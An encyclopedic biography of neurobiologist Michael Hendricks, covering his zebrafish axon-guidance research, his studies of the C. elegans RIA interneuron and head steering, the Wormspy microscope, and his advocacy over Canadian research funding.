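# Michael Hendricks: McGill neurobiologist and critic of cryonics and brain uploading

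## Training, appointments and the animals studied

Michael Hendricks is a neurobiologist at McGill University in Montreal. Their laboratory studies how small circuits of neurons produce behavior in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Hendricks has also publicly criticized cryonics (storing a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival) and brain uploading (simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its mind).

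Hendricks's research on the worm *C. elegans* is relevant to the dispute over cryonics and brain uploading. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm's whole nervous system since 1986, so they have had longer than with any other animal to learn what a map of connections does and does not explain. Many advocates of uploading hope that a similar map, made from a preserved human brain, would hold most of what a simulation needs. Hendricks works with the worm's map every day, and he drew on that experience in a 2015 essay against both ideas.

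### Career

In CIHR's *On the Mic with Mike #9*, an interview that the Canadian Institutes of Health Research filmed in November 2019, Hendricks recalls disliking biology at school and starting university planning to major in English and minor in music. A biology course for non-scientists, with field trips around Maine, changed their mind about the subject, and a course in developmental biology (how an embryo develops from a single cell) convinced them to pursue it. They also say they never took a course in neuroscience.

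Hendricks's curriculum vitae from his time at Harvard lists a biology degree, *cum laude*, from Bowdoin College in Maine (1991–1995) and a doctorate in life sciences from the National University of Singapore (2003–2007). For his doctorate, he studied the growth of nerve fibres in zebrafish embryos under Suresh Jesuthasan at the Temasek Life Sciences Laboratory. He also gave guest lectures in Singapore on the nature of biological information for a course on "biosemiotics".

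In 2008 Hendricks joined Yun Zhang's group at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow and switched from studying fish to studying worms. The best-known result of those years is about a single type of worm neuron whose activity follows the movements of the head. Neurotree, a user-edited family tree of scientists, dates the fellowship to 2008–2013.

Hendricks then joined McGill University. The Canadian Science Policy Conference's speaker listing, *Michael Hendricks* (2016), gives their position as assistant professor in the Department of Biology, and McGill's staff page, *Michael Hendricks*, now lists them as an associate professor. They also hold a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship for which universities nominate candidates. Meaghan Thurston's *$9M for McGill research through CRC Program* names Hendricks among the recipients of new chairs in a round from between late 2017 and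 2019. Theirs was a Tier 2 chair in Neurobiology and Behaviour. Tier 2 chairs are for "exceptional emerging researchers"; each provides the university with $100,000 a year for five years and can be renewed once.

McGill University's current list of chairholders gives the chair's title as "Neural Basis of Behaviour" and its term as 1 April 2022 to 31 March 2027. This is almost certainly the renewal, since four other McGill researchers who won new chairs in the same round have the same term dates.

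### How nerve fibres cross the midline of a fish brain

A neuron sends signals along its axon, a thin fibre that may be very long compared with the cell it comes from. In an embryo, the axon must first grow to the right place. The growth cone, a flattened, mobile structure at the axon's tip, extends and retracts fine projections and steers according to the chemical signals it meets. It covers long routes in stages, slowing or stopping at intermediate targets before continuing, often guided by different signals.

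Axons that connect the left and right halves of the brain must approach the midline, cross it, and not turn back. Biologists call a bundle of these crossing fibres a commissure. Hendricks studied the one between the two habenulae, a pair of small structures near the top of the zebrafish forebrain. Its axons cross a strip of midline tissue called the roof plate. Zebrafish embryos are transparent, so researchers can watch the crossing in a living animal under a microscope.

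Hendricks, Mathuru and colleagues (2008), in *Disruption of Esrom and Ryk*, used fluorescent proteins and dyes to film axons crossing the midline. The axons arrived in a bundle and splayed out at the inner edge of the habenula on their own side. One pioneer axon crossed while the rest stayed in place, and then more followed. The team tracked three growth cones and found that they grew fastest around the midline. The axons paused again at the edge of the opposite habenula, so both edges of the roof plate behaved as intermediate targets.

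The team then looked at fish with mutations in the gene for Esrom. This very large protein is a ubiquitin ligase, which attaches a small tag called ubiquitin to other proteins, commonly marking them for destruction. Esrom belongs to the PHR family, and most later work uses that name. Three days after fertilization, the mutants had no habenular commissure. Their axons paused at the near edge of the roof plate and went no further, though the growth cones there were still alive and active. Hendricks and colleagues filmed one that kept its complex shape and continued moving for several hours. Over a similar period, other mutant axons began to form endings in the habenula on their own side.

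Part of the defect was inside the axons. The protein Tsc2 holds back a growth-promoting pathway, and a phosphate group attached at a certain site switches it off. In cultured clumps of forebrain tissue, 20 from mutants and 20 from normal fish, the mutant growth cones had more of the switched-off form. 4E-BP1, a protein further down the same pathway, showed a similar change in a comparison of ten clumps from each group.

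Signals from the surrounding tissue also mattered. Cells at the inner edge of the habenula make a signalling protein called Wnt4a. When the team blocked its production, the axons reached the edge but did not cross, much as in the *esrom* mutants. When they interfered with Ryk, a receptor for Wnt-type signals, axons crossed, reached the far boundary, forked, turned round and crossed back. EphB receptors appeared on the axon surface only in the crossing zone, which suggested a role in crossing, but a treatment meant to interfere with them left the commissure intact. The evidence that the boundary is a signalling centre is therefore good, but the links between Esrom and the particular signals there remained weak.

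After the move to Harvard, Hendricks and Jesuthasan published a follow-up paper on the mechanism, *PHR regulates growth cone pausing at intermediate targets through microtubule disassembly* (2009). Microtubules are stiff protein rods that run along the inside of an axon and into the growth cone, and cells continually build them and take them apart. Mouse mutants without a working PHR protein have too many microtubules in their growth cones. Other researchers had attributed this to an overactive chain of enzymes that includes the proteins DLK and p38. Hendricks and Jesuthasan asked whether that chain and the surplus microtubules caused the axons to go wrong.

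Their films showed microtubules in mutant growth cones bending into loops. A loop formed when a microtubule drew back from the edge of the growth cone without disassembling. The p38 explanation failed in the fish, where p38 was no more active than normal. A related enzyme, JNK, was more active, but blocking it did not get rid of the loops.

Drugs that act directly on microtubules gave clearer results. Taxol, which stabilizes microtubules, produced the same defect as the mutation. Nocodazole, which breaks them down, prevented loops in cultured cells, and briefly treating living mutant embryos with it reduced the guidance defect at the intermediate target. Hendricks and Jesuthasan proposed that a paused growth cone has to dismantle some of its microtubules before it can leave, and that PHR causes this dismantling.

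The experiment in living embryos is the strongest part of the case because it links the microtubules to the axon's route, not only to the growth cone's appearance. How PHR controls the dismantling of microtubules was still unknown. One enzyme had been ruled out, and blocking the other made no difference. *The PHR proteins*, a review, reports that taxol rescued the abnormal growth cones of sensory neurons from one strain of mutant mice, which suggests that PHR stabilizes microtubules in those neurons, the reverse of its apparent role in fish. Differences in the type of neuron, the stage of development or the culture method may explain the conflict, according to the review. The 2009 conclusion is therefore safest as a claim about these axons in zebrafish.

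Later work found that the protein also plays a role in axon repair in fish. In *The ubiquitin ligase PHR promotes directional regrowth of spinal zebrafish axons*, researchers cut single axons with a laser. The regrowing axons sprouted in several directions and corrected the misdirected sprouts only if PHR was working. The review *Breaking It Down* describes how worms with a faulty copy of RPM-1, their version of the protein, form defective synapses and grow axons that overshoot or take the wrong path.

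### The worm and its wiring diagram

By the end of the doctorate, Hendricks wanted to know what finished circuits do, and that interest, not RPM-1, drew them to worms. Hendricks told CIHR that zebrafish had too many neurons and moved too fast for this work. Worms crawl slowly and have few neurons, which connect in the same way from animal to animal.

The adult hermaphrodite, the form that most laboratories study, has 302 neurons. Neurons pass chemical signals to other cells at contacts called synapses. Sensory neurons respond to the outside world, for instance to a smell or a touch, and motor neurons drive the muscles. Interneurons sit between them and attract much of the interest because they bring together information from different sources.

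John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the worm's wiring diagram, now called a connectome, in 1986. They cut worms into thousands of extremely thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced each fibre from image to image by eye. The diagram combined data from several animals and included roughly 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Later reconstructions of other worms have shown that the wiring is similar but not identical between individuals, and that most of the differences are in the weaker connections.

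Brenner had picked the species in the 1960s with this sort of completeness in mind. Hendricks told CIHR the attraction was that "you could enumerate all the parts" by reading the whole genome and tracing every cell in the adult back through its divisions to the egg. The cells divide in the same pattern every time, so a researcher can find the same named neuron in one worm after another. Nobody can do that in a mouse, where researchers can usually find only neurons of the same type.

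A hermaphrodite worm fertilizes its own eggs, so the members of a laboratory strain are nearly identical genetically. *Hendricks Lab*, a page that the Université du Québec à Montréal posted for a 2018 summer school, presents the laboratory's own argument that researchers can study in detail how a change in a gene or in the surroundings alters the brain and behavior, because the worms share both genes and anatomy. If two groups of worms behave differently after different treatments, inherited differences are unlikely to be the reason.

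The same page calls *C. elegans* the only animal with a completely mapped nervous system, but this is out of date. By 2024 a large consortium had mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons.

Uniformity also limits what worm research can show, because most of it uses one strain that biologists took from the wild in the 1950s. Erik Andersen, a geneticist at Northwestern University who collects wild worms, compares this in Futurum Careers' *Why worms matter* to studying all of human biology by looking at one person. His objection matters more for studying how a species varies than for studying how a given circuit makes a worm turn its head in response to a smell, since variation between animals mostly makes that harder to work out.

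### Calcium imaging

A wiring diagram is made from dead tissue and doesn't show which neurons are active at a given moment. Hendricks uses calcium imaging to track that activity.

Calcium is thousands of times scarcer inside a resting neuron than in the fluid outside. When the neuron becomes active, the voltage across its membrane changes, channels in the membrane open, and calcium flows in. To see this, researchers use an engineered protein, most often GCaMP, which combines a green fluorescent part with a part that binds calcium. When calcium binds, the protein changes shape and glows more brightly under blue light. Researchers insert its gene into the worm's DNA next to a control sequence that is active only in chosen neurons, so the worm makes the protein itself in those cells. Because the worm's body is transparent, they can film the neurons in an intact, living animal without surgery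 or electrodes.

Neurons differ in how much of the protein they make, so raw brightness means little. Researchers usually report the change relative to a baseline:

ΔF/F₀ = (F − F₀) / F₀

Here F is the brightness at a given moment and F₀ is the brightness at rest, so a value of 0.5 means that the neuron is 50 percent brighter than its baseline. The measure is indirect, and very fast events blur together because calcium changes more slowly than voltage and the protein adds its own delay. But imaging shows where in a cell the calcium rises, which a single electrode in the cell body cannot do, and this proved very important for the Harvard work.

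Worms have no eyes, but they avoid blue light, which complicates experiments that use blue light to make GCaMP glow. The same problem arises in optogenetics, which uses a light-sensitive protein to switch neurons on with light. Hendricks described two controls to CIHR. One is to use mutant worms that do not react to blue light. The other works only for optogenetics. The light-sensitive protein needs a helper chemical, all-trans-retinal, which the experimenter has to supply, so any response in worms that did not receive it must be a response to the light itself.

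Asked in the same interview whether worms, which have 302 neurons, are sentient, Hendricks said no. But Hendricks thinks that nearly every animal needs some way to tell the effects of its own movements from events in the outside world, and that the circuits for this are so basic that worms and humans probably share them. Hendricks called this "an assertion that remains to be proven".

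## Harvard: how one interneuron tracks head movement

By the time of that remark, Hendricks had found a candidate for such a circuit. In 2012 *Nature* published *Compartmentalized calcium dynamics in a C. elegans interneuron encode head movement*, by Hendricks, Ha, Maffey and Zhang. The paper is about RIA, a pair of interneurons in the worm's head that receive both sensory signals and signals about head movement. Each RIA neuron has a single unbranched axon. The team found that calcium can rise in one stretch of this axon while it falls in another, depending on which way the head is bending.

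Two parts of the same fibre in RIA carry different signals at the same time, whereas textbooks usually describe a neuron as adding up its inputs and sending one result down its axon. Biologists had seen this kind of local activity mostly in animals with larger and more complicated neurons.

### From a head bend to a calcium signal

A crawling worm lies on its side and moves by bending alternately towards its back (dorsally) and its belly (ventrally). Four motor neurons called SMD, one pair for each direction, help bend the head. In *A sensory-motor neuron type mediates proprioceptive coordination of steering in C. elegans*, researchers filmed these cells in freely moving worms. Calcium in the dorsal pair rose during dorsal bends and fell during ventral ones, while calcium in the ventral pair showed the opposite pattern.

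The SMD neurons also form synapses with RIA. RIA's axon runs through the nerve ring, a loop of fibres around the throat that serves as the worm's brain. The dorsal SMD neurons contact one stretch of the axon, nrD, and the ventral SMD neurons contact another, nrV. RIA synapses back onto the SMD neurons in the same places, so each stretch forms a small loop with the motor neurons for one direction.

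When the head bends dorsally, the dorsal SMD neurons release acetylcholine, which many worm motor neurons also use to make muscles contract. It binds to GAR-3, a muscarinic receptor on RIA. Receptors of this type start a chain of reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel themselves. These reactions release calcium from stores within the axon, and calcium rises in nrD. When the head bends ventrally, the ventral SMD neurons release acetylcholine instead, and calcium rises in nrV while it falls in nrD.

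The source of the calcium helps explain why the signal stays local. A change in voltage tends to spread along an axon and can open calcium channels over its whole length, but calcium from internal stores can stay close to the receptors that triggered its release.

Sensory neurons send signals to RIA by a different route, through other interneurons, and this input depends on glutamate, another transmitter. It changes calcium along the whole axon at once. When an attractive smell disappears, calcium rises in both nrD and nrV. The 2012 team found that the local and whole-axon signals could occur at the same time and that they added together.

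### The evidence

The team held each worm in a microfluidic chip, a small clear block with channels about as wide as the animal. The channel gripped the body but left the head free to bend, and a stream of fluid carried smells past the nose. This let the researchers change the smell, watch the head and measure the brightness of nrD and nrV in the same recording. Luo, Wen and colleagues later adapted the set-up for a study of salt, *Dynamic encoding of perception, memory and movement* (2014), taking up to five images a second with exposures of a tenth of a second.

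*Neuronal sub‐compartmentalization*, a review of local activity within neurons, summarizes the main correlations from the 2012 experiment. Calcium rose in the dorsal stretch with dorsal bends and in the ventral stretch with ventral bends, so the two were anti-correlated. The pattern also appears in freely crawling worms. In *An epifluorescence microscope design for naturalistic behavior and cellular activity* (2026), researchers measured the head angle in each frame of their recordings and found that nrV was brightest when the head was furthest towards the belly and nrD when it was furthest towards the back.

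Other head neurons follow the same rhythm as SMD, so correlation alone would not identify SMD as the source. In *An extrasynaptic GABAergic signal modulates a pattern of forward movement*, researchers filmed a group of motor neurons called RME, which use the transmitter GABA, in a chip that let the worm bend its head. The activity of these cells also alternated with dorsal and ventral bends.

The case for the SMD route therefore depends on the experiments that interfered with it. The local signals in RIA required both acetylcholine from the head motor neurons and GAR-3 in RIA itself. A later paper from Hendricks's laboratory, *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ouellette, Desrochers and colleagues, 2018), reports that mutants without GAR-3 lose the movement signal but keep the sensory one. Activity in nrD and nrV then becomes symmetrical. This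 is good evidence that the two signals have separate mechanisms, since a general loss of calcium activity would have removed both.

Disrupting the local signal changed how far the worms' heads swung to each side, so RIA influences head movement as well as tracking it. This does not show that the signal helps worms turn towards a smell, because a worm could bend its head too far or not far enough and still do so.

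### One head sweep

Suppose a worm swings its head from fully dorsal to fully ventral. The ΔF/F₀ values below for each stretch of the axon are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Moment | nrD | nrV | nrV minus nrD | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head fully dorsal | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Head straight, moving ventrally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Head fully ventral | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
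| Head fully ventral, attractive smell just lost | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

During the sweep, the difference between the two stretches follows the head's position while their average stays the same. In the last row, the loss of the smell adds 0.2 to both stretches, which raises the average but leaves the difference unchanged. One axon can therefore carry separate signals for head position and smell.

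The motor neurons are most active while the head is moving, but calcium in nrV peaks when the head reaches the end of its swing. This would be expected if calcium builds up for as long as the motor neurons are active. In that case, the speed at which nrV brightens is a better guide to the motor signal than its brightness, so the 2026 study also plotted the rate of change in brightness.

### Why a copy of a motor signal could help a worm steer

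When a nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it often sends a copy to other neurons. Neuroscientists call this copy a corollary discharge. Eye movements are the standard example in humans. The image on the retina shifts whenever the eyes move, but the room seems to stay still. If a person gently pushes on the side of one eye, the room seems to jump, because the brain sent no command for that movement and so there was no copy.

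A worm following a smell has a related problem. Its smell-sensing neurons all sample the fluid at the tip of the nose, too close together to compare one side with the other. As the head swings through a patch where the smell is stronger on one side, the concentration at the nose rises and falls. The worm can't tell from a drop in concentration alone which side has the weaker smell. To work that out, it has to combine the change in smell with the position of its head at that moment.

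RIA has both pieces of information. In the last row of the table, the smell fades while the head is fully ventral, and nrV reaches 0.6. If RIA released its transmitter only where calcium exceeded 0.5, it would signal to the ventral SMD neurons but not the dorsal ones. If that signal inhibited the ventral neurons, the next ventral bend would be smaller and the worm's path would curve dorsally, towards the smell.

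The threshold in this example is an assumption, but the circuit needs some step like it. If the two signals only added, losing the smell would affect both sides equally and the worm would have no reason to turn one way. The 2012 recordings show that one cell carries both signals, but not that worms combine them this way to steer. Calcium recordings from RIA also cannot show whether RIA excites or inhibits the cells it contacts. Ouellette and colleagues later found that head position also controls RIA's response to a smell, which gives the circuit another way to combine the two signals.

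It is also unclear how much of the signal is a copy of a command. According to the study that filmed the SMD neurons in freely moving worms, these neurons are also proprioceptive, meaning they respond to the bending of the body. Some of what they pass to RIA may therefore reflect a bend that has already happened. Either kind of signal would give RIA the position of the head, and both would produce the same correlation with head bends. "Corollary discharge" is a reasonable name for the part that comes from the command, but the imaging does not show how large that part is.

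Kaplan, Nichols and Zimmer (2018), in *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans*, reviewed recordings from many worm interneurons and found that most follow broad features of behavior, such as the worm's speed or whether it is moving forwards or backwards. The one exception was RIA, whose activity follows the posture of the head from moment to moment.

The same review warns that an apparent response to a stimulus in a calcium recording can be a response to the movement that the stimulus provokes. When the researchers averaged many trials, for example, the interneuron AVA appeared to respond to a rise in oxygen with a long, gradual increase in calcium, but single trials showed no gradual increase. AVA switched on whenever the worm reversed, and worms reversed more often when oxygen was high. The opposite signals in nrD and nrV make this mistake less likely for head bends, but a change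 along the whole of RIA's axon could still partly result from the worm's behavior.

### Learning to avoid harmful bacteria

Zhang's group had become interested in RIA through its work on learning. *C. elegans* eats bacteria, and some bacteria make it ill. Worms that have never encountered the harmful strain PA14 prefer its smell to that of OP50, the harmless strain that laboratories feed them. They lose this preference after feeding on PA14 for several hours.

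In *Functional Organization of a Neural Network for Aversive Olfactory Learning*, Ha, Hendricks and colleagues (2010) set out to find the neurons responsible. Hendricks, the second of ten authors, helped design and perform the experiments, analyse the data and write the paper.

The team put single worms in tiny droplets of liquid and blew air over them that smelled of one strain and then of the other, switching every 30 seconds for 12 cycles. A swimming worm makes fewer sharp turns when it smells something attractive. Software counted the turns, and the researchers calculated a choice index:

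choice index = (turning rate in OP50 smell − turning rate in PA14 smell) / (sum of the two rates)

If a worm turns 0.2 times a second in the smell of OP50 and 0.1 times a second in that of PA14, the index is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, and the worm prefers PA14. The index was positive in untrained worms and close to zero in trained ones. The learning index is the difference between these two values. Worms that smelled PA14 for six hours while eating OP50 did not learn, so the smell was not enough without the harmful food.

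Ha and colleagues used the wiring diagram to pick out neurons that link the smell-sensing cells to the motor neurons through many synapses. They then killed one type at a time with a laser in young worms, let the animals grow up, and compared them with worms that had been handled the same way but kept all their neurons. Worms without RIA still preferred PA14 before training, but kept that preference afterwards. Killing the SMD neurons also disrupted learning without changing the original preference much.

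Removing another interneuron, AIZ, had the opposite effect. Worms without AIZ had no preference before training but avoided PA14 afterward, so their learning index was about normal. Together these results are strong evidence that the original preference and the learned change depend on different neurons. If killing RIA had only made the worms worse at smelling or turning, their original preference should have weakened too. The worms also could not learn when the team killed RIA by a genetic method and tested them while they crawled.

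Calcium imaging showed that two types of smell-sensing neuron, AWC and AWB, responded to the bacteria in the same way before and after training. Because the worms' behavior had changed, Ha and colleagues concluded that learning alters what happens further along the circuit. They did not film RIA in this study, so they could only infer its exact contribution from what worms without it could no longer do.

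In a later paper, *Two insulin-like peptides antagonistically regulate aversive olfactory learning in C. elegans*, Chen, Hendricks and colleagues (2013) studied how two small signalling proteins related to insulin affect RIA. Hendricks was the second of six authors. The first protein, INS-6, comes from a pair of sensory neurons called ASI and turns down the gene for the second, INS-7, in other sensory neurons called URX. Without INS-6, URX makes more INS-7, which interferes with an insulin-type receptor in RIA and prevents learning.

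The effect of INS-7 on learning depends on which neuron makes it. In worms that lacked both proteins, restoring INS-7 in ASI, in the sensory neuron ADF or in the motor neuron RIM did not change learning, according to a figure legend from the paper reproduced in the database WormBase. Chen and colleagues also found that extra INS-7 from URX and the loss of INS-6 both altered the properties of RIA. A diagram of synapses shows that URX connects to RIA, but not how much INS-7 URX is making, and in this case that amount determines whether the worm can learn.

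### Finding the way back to a remembered saltiness

The 2014 study by Luo and colleagues tested responses to salt instead of smell. Hendricks was one of its fourteen authors and shared first authorship with three others. The team placed worms on large plates where the salt concentration rose steadily from one side to the other. Worms raised at 50 millimolar (a unit of concentration) moved up the gradient if they started at 25 and down it if they started at 75. Worms raised at 100 moved up from 75. The worms headed for the concentration they had been raised at, and several hours at a new concentration changed their target.

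A single sensory neuron, ASER, was essential for movement in both directions. When the researchers killed it, the worms could no longer navigate, while killing its partner on the left side of the head had no measurable effect. The team then used blue light to activate ASER optogenetically in mutants that do not normally react to that light. Activating the neuron made worms turn more often when they were below their preferred concentration and less often when they were above it. The same neuron can therefore have opposite effects on behavior, depending on what the worm has experienced.

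Calcium imaging suggested that the memory might be in ASER itself. When salt fell steadily in the range below the preferred level, ASER produced large waves of calcium that lasted as long as the change did. The same fall above the preferred level also produced short, separate bursts. These patterns were much the same in mutants whose neurons could not properly release transmitters or peptides, so ASER seems to produce them largely by itself. A researcher can tell from the patterns whether a worm is above or below its preferred level. It is harder to test whether the neurons that receive ASER's signals use the patterns in the same way, and Luo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily reproduce such complex activity artificially.

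Activity in the next neurons in the circuit, the interneurons AIB and AIY, followed the worm's movements and not the salt or the memory. Killing AIY or AIZ alone had almost no effect, but killing both disrupted movement in both directions. Killing AIB alone weakened only movement down the gradient. Removing one type of neuron at a time would not have revealed much of this, because one cell can compensate for the loss of another.

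The study also limits how widely RIA's proposed role in steering applies. On these gentle salt gradients, worms travelling across the slope corrected their course with sharp turns, which were more likely to point them the right way, rather than by gradually curving towards the side they preferred. When the team silenced AIB, AIY and AIZ in various combinations, the worms still aimed these turns correctly. Luo and colleagues concluded that the signal from ASER must reach the motor system by other pathways, which the wiring diagram does not directly show.

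## The McGill laboratory and work on research funding

The salt experiments left open whether RIA helps a worm steer in any situation, and Hendricks's laboratory at McGill took up that question. Hendricks told CIHR in 2019 that the laboratory had six members and that they could not manage a much larger one.

The laboratory mainly studies how a small circuit combines what an animal senses with what the animal is doing. Biologists call sensation caused by an animal's own movement reafference, and sensation caused by the outside world exafference. Hendricks's favourite example is tickling. People can't tickle themselves because they expect the touch of their own hand, but many people with schizophrenia can, and Hendricks connects this with symptoms such as hearing voices. The rise and fall of a smell as a worm swings its head is also reafference.

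### A smell on one side of the head

Worms find the source of a smell in two ways. As they crawl forwards, they turn more often if the smell has been fading over tens of seconds, and they steer by curving gradually towards the side where it is stronger. Killing RIA hardly affects the first method, so a worm without RIA can still reach the source. Ouellette and colleagues therefore needed a test that depended on the head alone.

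The team held each worm by the middle of its body with gentle suction while two streams of liquid flowed past its head, one on each side. One stream contained isoamyl alcohol, which has a banana-like smell that attracts worms. After a minute they swapped the streams, so that a worm that tended to bend one way would not seem to prefer the smell. They scored each worm by the share of the two minutes its head spent in the scented stream.

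The 13 normal worms clearly preferred the smell. Another 20 worms made tetanus toxin in RIA, which stops a neuron from releasing transmitter at its synapses but leaves it able to receive signals. These worms showed no preference, and neither did 20 worms treated with scopolamine, a drug that blocks muscarinic receptors and abolishes RIA's movement signals. The three groups differed statistically significantly (p = 0.0055). The toxin result is more informative because the toxin acted only in RIA, while the drug could reach muscarinic receptors all over the body.

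### The gate and the switch

In a second set of experiments, Ouellette and colleagues removed the smell at a set moment while filming both the head and the calcium in RIA. Worms whose heads were bent when the smell disappeared quickly pulled their heads back. Since a bent head soon swings back anyway, the team compared these trials with others in which the smell appeared or nothing changed. In 112 trials with the head bent, only the loss of the smell caused this quick withdrawal (p = 0.0007). In 266 trials with the head roughly straight, changing the smell had no detectable effect (p = 0.39).

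Worms with tetanus toxin in RIA did not make the quick withdrawal, and neither did mutants without GAR-3, the receptor that RIA's movement signals depend on. It is less certain that the withdrawal depends on GAR-3 in RIA itself. Putting a working copy of the gene back into RIA alone only partly restored the withdrawal, and these worms did not differ significantly from the mutants. GAR-3 may also matter in other cells, or the replacement gene may not have worked properly.

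Unexpectedly, losing the smell also affected the loop outside nrD and nrV, the part of RIA's axon where the sensory pathways connect. Calcium there showed a large rise if the head was bent in either direction, and little or none if it was straight. The team counted a head as bent if it was more than halfway to its furthest position, which gave 42 bent and 84 straight trials. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001).

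Mutants without GAR-3, which lack the movement signals in nrD and nrV, still responded more strongly to smell when the head was bent. This is good evidence that head position reaches the sensory side of the circuit by a route other than those signals. The experiment included only 12 trials with a bent head in these mutants, so it could have missed a moderate weakening of the effect.

Ouellette and colleagues combined these findings in a "gate-and-switch" model. The gate lets a strong sensory signal into RIA only when the head is bent. The switch is the difference in calcium between nrD and nrV, which directs RIA's output towards the dorsal or ventral motor neurons. Without a gate, losing a smell while the head was straight could inhibit both sides at once and disrupt the worm's crawling.

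The team measured the gating directly, but its source is unknown. They suspect a neuron that senses the bend of the head. The switch is a proposal with some indirect support. In a separate study, Zhang's group at Harvard blocked RIA's output in either nrD or nrV, and the worms curved in the direction the model predicts. But the McGill team did not record how the motor neurons responded to RIA. The idea that RIA inhibits them is based on worms swinging their heads further when RIA is impaired.

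Inhibition alone probably cannot explain the quick withdrawal, as Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge. To pull its head back that fast, the worm must also contract the muscles on the other side. The wiring complicates the explanation further, because nrD and nrV each send signals to both the dorsal and the ventral motor neurons. These contacts sit at different places on the motor neurons, so some may excite and others inhibit. The wiring diagram doesn't show their effects. To determine them, researchers would need to identify the receptors and record from the motor neurons.

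Another difficulty was that calcium in nrD and nrV rose slightly after the head had moved in these held worms, which seems too late to direct a fast response. Ouellette and colleagues proposed that the movement signal adds to the sensory one and makes calcium peak sooner on the side the head is bent toward. They found this difference in timing, and the earlier peak coincided with the withdrawal, but that doesn't show that the peak caused it.

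### Wormspy: recording from crawling worms

A worm held in a chip does not behave quite like one that can move freely. In 2019 Hendricks was using a sabbatical to build a small microscope that could follow a crawling worm. His laboratory published a design of this kind, called Wormspy, in 2026 as *An epifluorescence microscope design for naturalistic behavior and cellular activity*. Four of the five authors, including Hendricks, were at McGill.

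Most microscopes that track worms move the platform under the animal, and worms are very sensitive to the vibration this causes. Wormspy moves the microscope instead. One camera films the worm's posture while another films the glow of the calcium sensor, and software keeps the animal centred and in focus. It can follow a worm for more than half an hour.

More expensive systems can record from most of the neurons in a crawling worm's head. Researchers using them usually put the sensor in or around each cell's nucleus, because the fibres are too tangled to tell apart, so they miss signals confined to an axon. Wormspy records from only one or a few chosen neurons, but it can show signals in separate parts of the same fibre.

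The team first tried it on cells whose behavior they could predict. Muscles on each side of the body brightened as the worm bent toward that side. The sensory neuron ASH, which detects harmful stimuli, became active as ten worms ran into a barrier of concentrated glycerol and backed away. AWC, which responds when food smells fade, became active as 13 worms put their noses outside a patch of bacteria.

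RIA was a harder test because nrD and nrV are parts of a single thin axon. The team filmed seven worms at ten images a second and analysed 20 seconds of uninterrupted forward crawling from each. Software rotated each image to cancel the turning of the head, then outlined nrD and nrV. The two parts showed opposite signals, as expected, but not the lag the team had seen in restrained worms. Calcium rose fastest when the head was moving fastest.

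The paper suggests that the difference arises because held worms rarely swing their heads regularly and spend much of their time trying to reverse. Some of the earlier delay could also have come from the sensor rather than the neuron, because the 2018 study used GCaMP3 and the new one used GCaMP6f, a faster version. Either way, the new timing makes it easier to believe that the movement signal helps direct the head. The seven worms were not responding to a smell, though, so the gate and the switch still need testing in freely moving animals.

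Other laboratories had already built microscopes for crawling worms, and the paper describes Wormspy as "not functionally unique". Its advantages are its lower cost, standard parts, and free plans and software.

### The campaign over early-career grants

When CIHR, the federal agency that funds health research in Canada, asked Hendricks about his laboratory's next few years, he said it depended on "how CIHR success rates go". He had spent much of 2016 campaigning against changes to the agency's grants.

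CIHR had begun moving about 45% of its grant money into a new Foundation Scheme, which gave long-term grants to researchers with strong records. The rest went to a Project Scheme, which funded specific ideas from researchers at any career stage. The agency cancelled two competitions to make room for the change and replaced face-to-face review panels with online reviews.

In March 2016 Hendricks, then an assistant professor, wrote an open letter calling the funding situation a crisis for researchers in their first five years as independent scientists. According to the news site Motherboard, more than 100 people signed it, although many young scientists feared that speaking out would hurt their chances of a grant. Hendricks and others also founded the Association of Canadian Early Career Health Researchers.

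The association had 110 members when CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported on the dispute. It calculated that early-career researchers had typically received about 18% of CIHR's research funding each year. They received 5% of the money from the first Foundation competition, although CIHR had intended them to have 15% of the grants. CIHR said this was partly because their grants lasted five years while established researchers could get seven. The shorter term explains only some of the gap, because 15% of the grants, at the same yearly amount as everyone else's, would still have given them about 11% of the money.

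CIHR's president, Alain Beaudet, blamed demographics, saying that senior scientists were staying productive and retiring later. Hendricks replied that CIHR had increased the money per established scientist by cutting it for everyone else. The speed of the change supports Hendricks, because an ageing workforce would have reduced the younger group's share gradually.

After protests from scientists and 15 university presidents, CIHR set aside at least $30 million for early-career researchers in the 2016 Project competition and promised no further reforms for the time being. Hendricks called the sum inadequate. The association wanted success rates and funding distributed proportionately among early-career, mid-career and senior researchers.

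The association later got part of what it wanted. *Speaking up for Young Scientists* (Young, 2017) reports that CIHR agreed to fund early-career researchers in proportion to their share of applicants in the Project competition. That made success rates equal, but not necessarily grant sizes. CIHR's *International Peer Review Expert Panel report* also criticized how the agency had handled the reforms, blaming poor implementation, tight budgets and too many simultaneous changes for a loss of trust in the agency. With so many critics pressing CIHR, it is hard to say how much the association achieved by itself.

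In the same year Hendricks and 24 co-authors published a *Science* article on preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them. *Preprints for the life sciences* (Berg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2016) summarized opinions from a meeting of scientists, journals and funders. ASAPbio, the group behind the meeting, later corrected the article's claim about review times. The median had grown from 85 days to more than 150 over a decade at *Nature*, but not at journals as a whole.

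### Gender gaps in grants

The new schemes also let researchers study how reviewers judge men and women. Reviewers in the Foundation Scheme were told to focus on the applicant, whose "caliber" made up 75% of the first-stage score, while those in the Project Scheme were told to focus on the proposed research. If women did worse only when reviewers focused on the applicant, the quality of their proposals was unlikely to be the reason.

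Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019), in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, used this as a natural experiment, in which an outside change, rather than a researcher, sorts people into the groups being compared. Their study in *The Lancet* covered 23,918 applications from 7,093 lead researchers between 2011 and 2016. They adjusted for age and field of research and accounted for the many people who had applied more than once.

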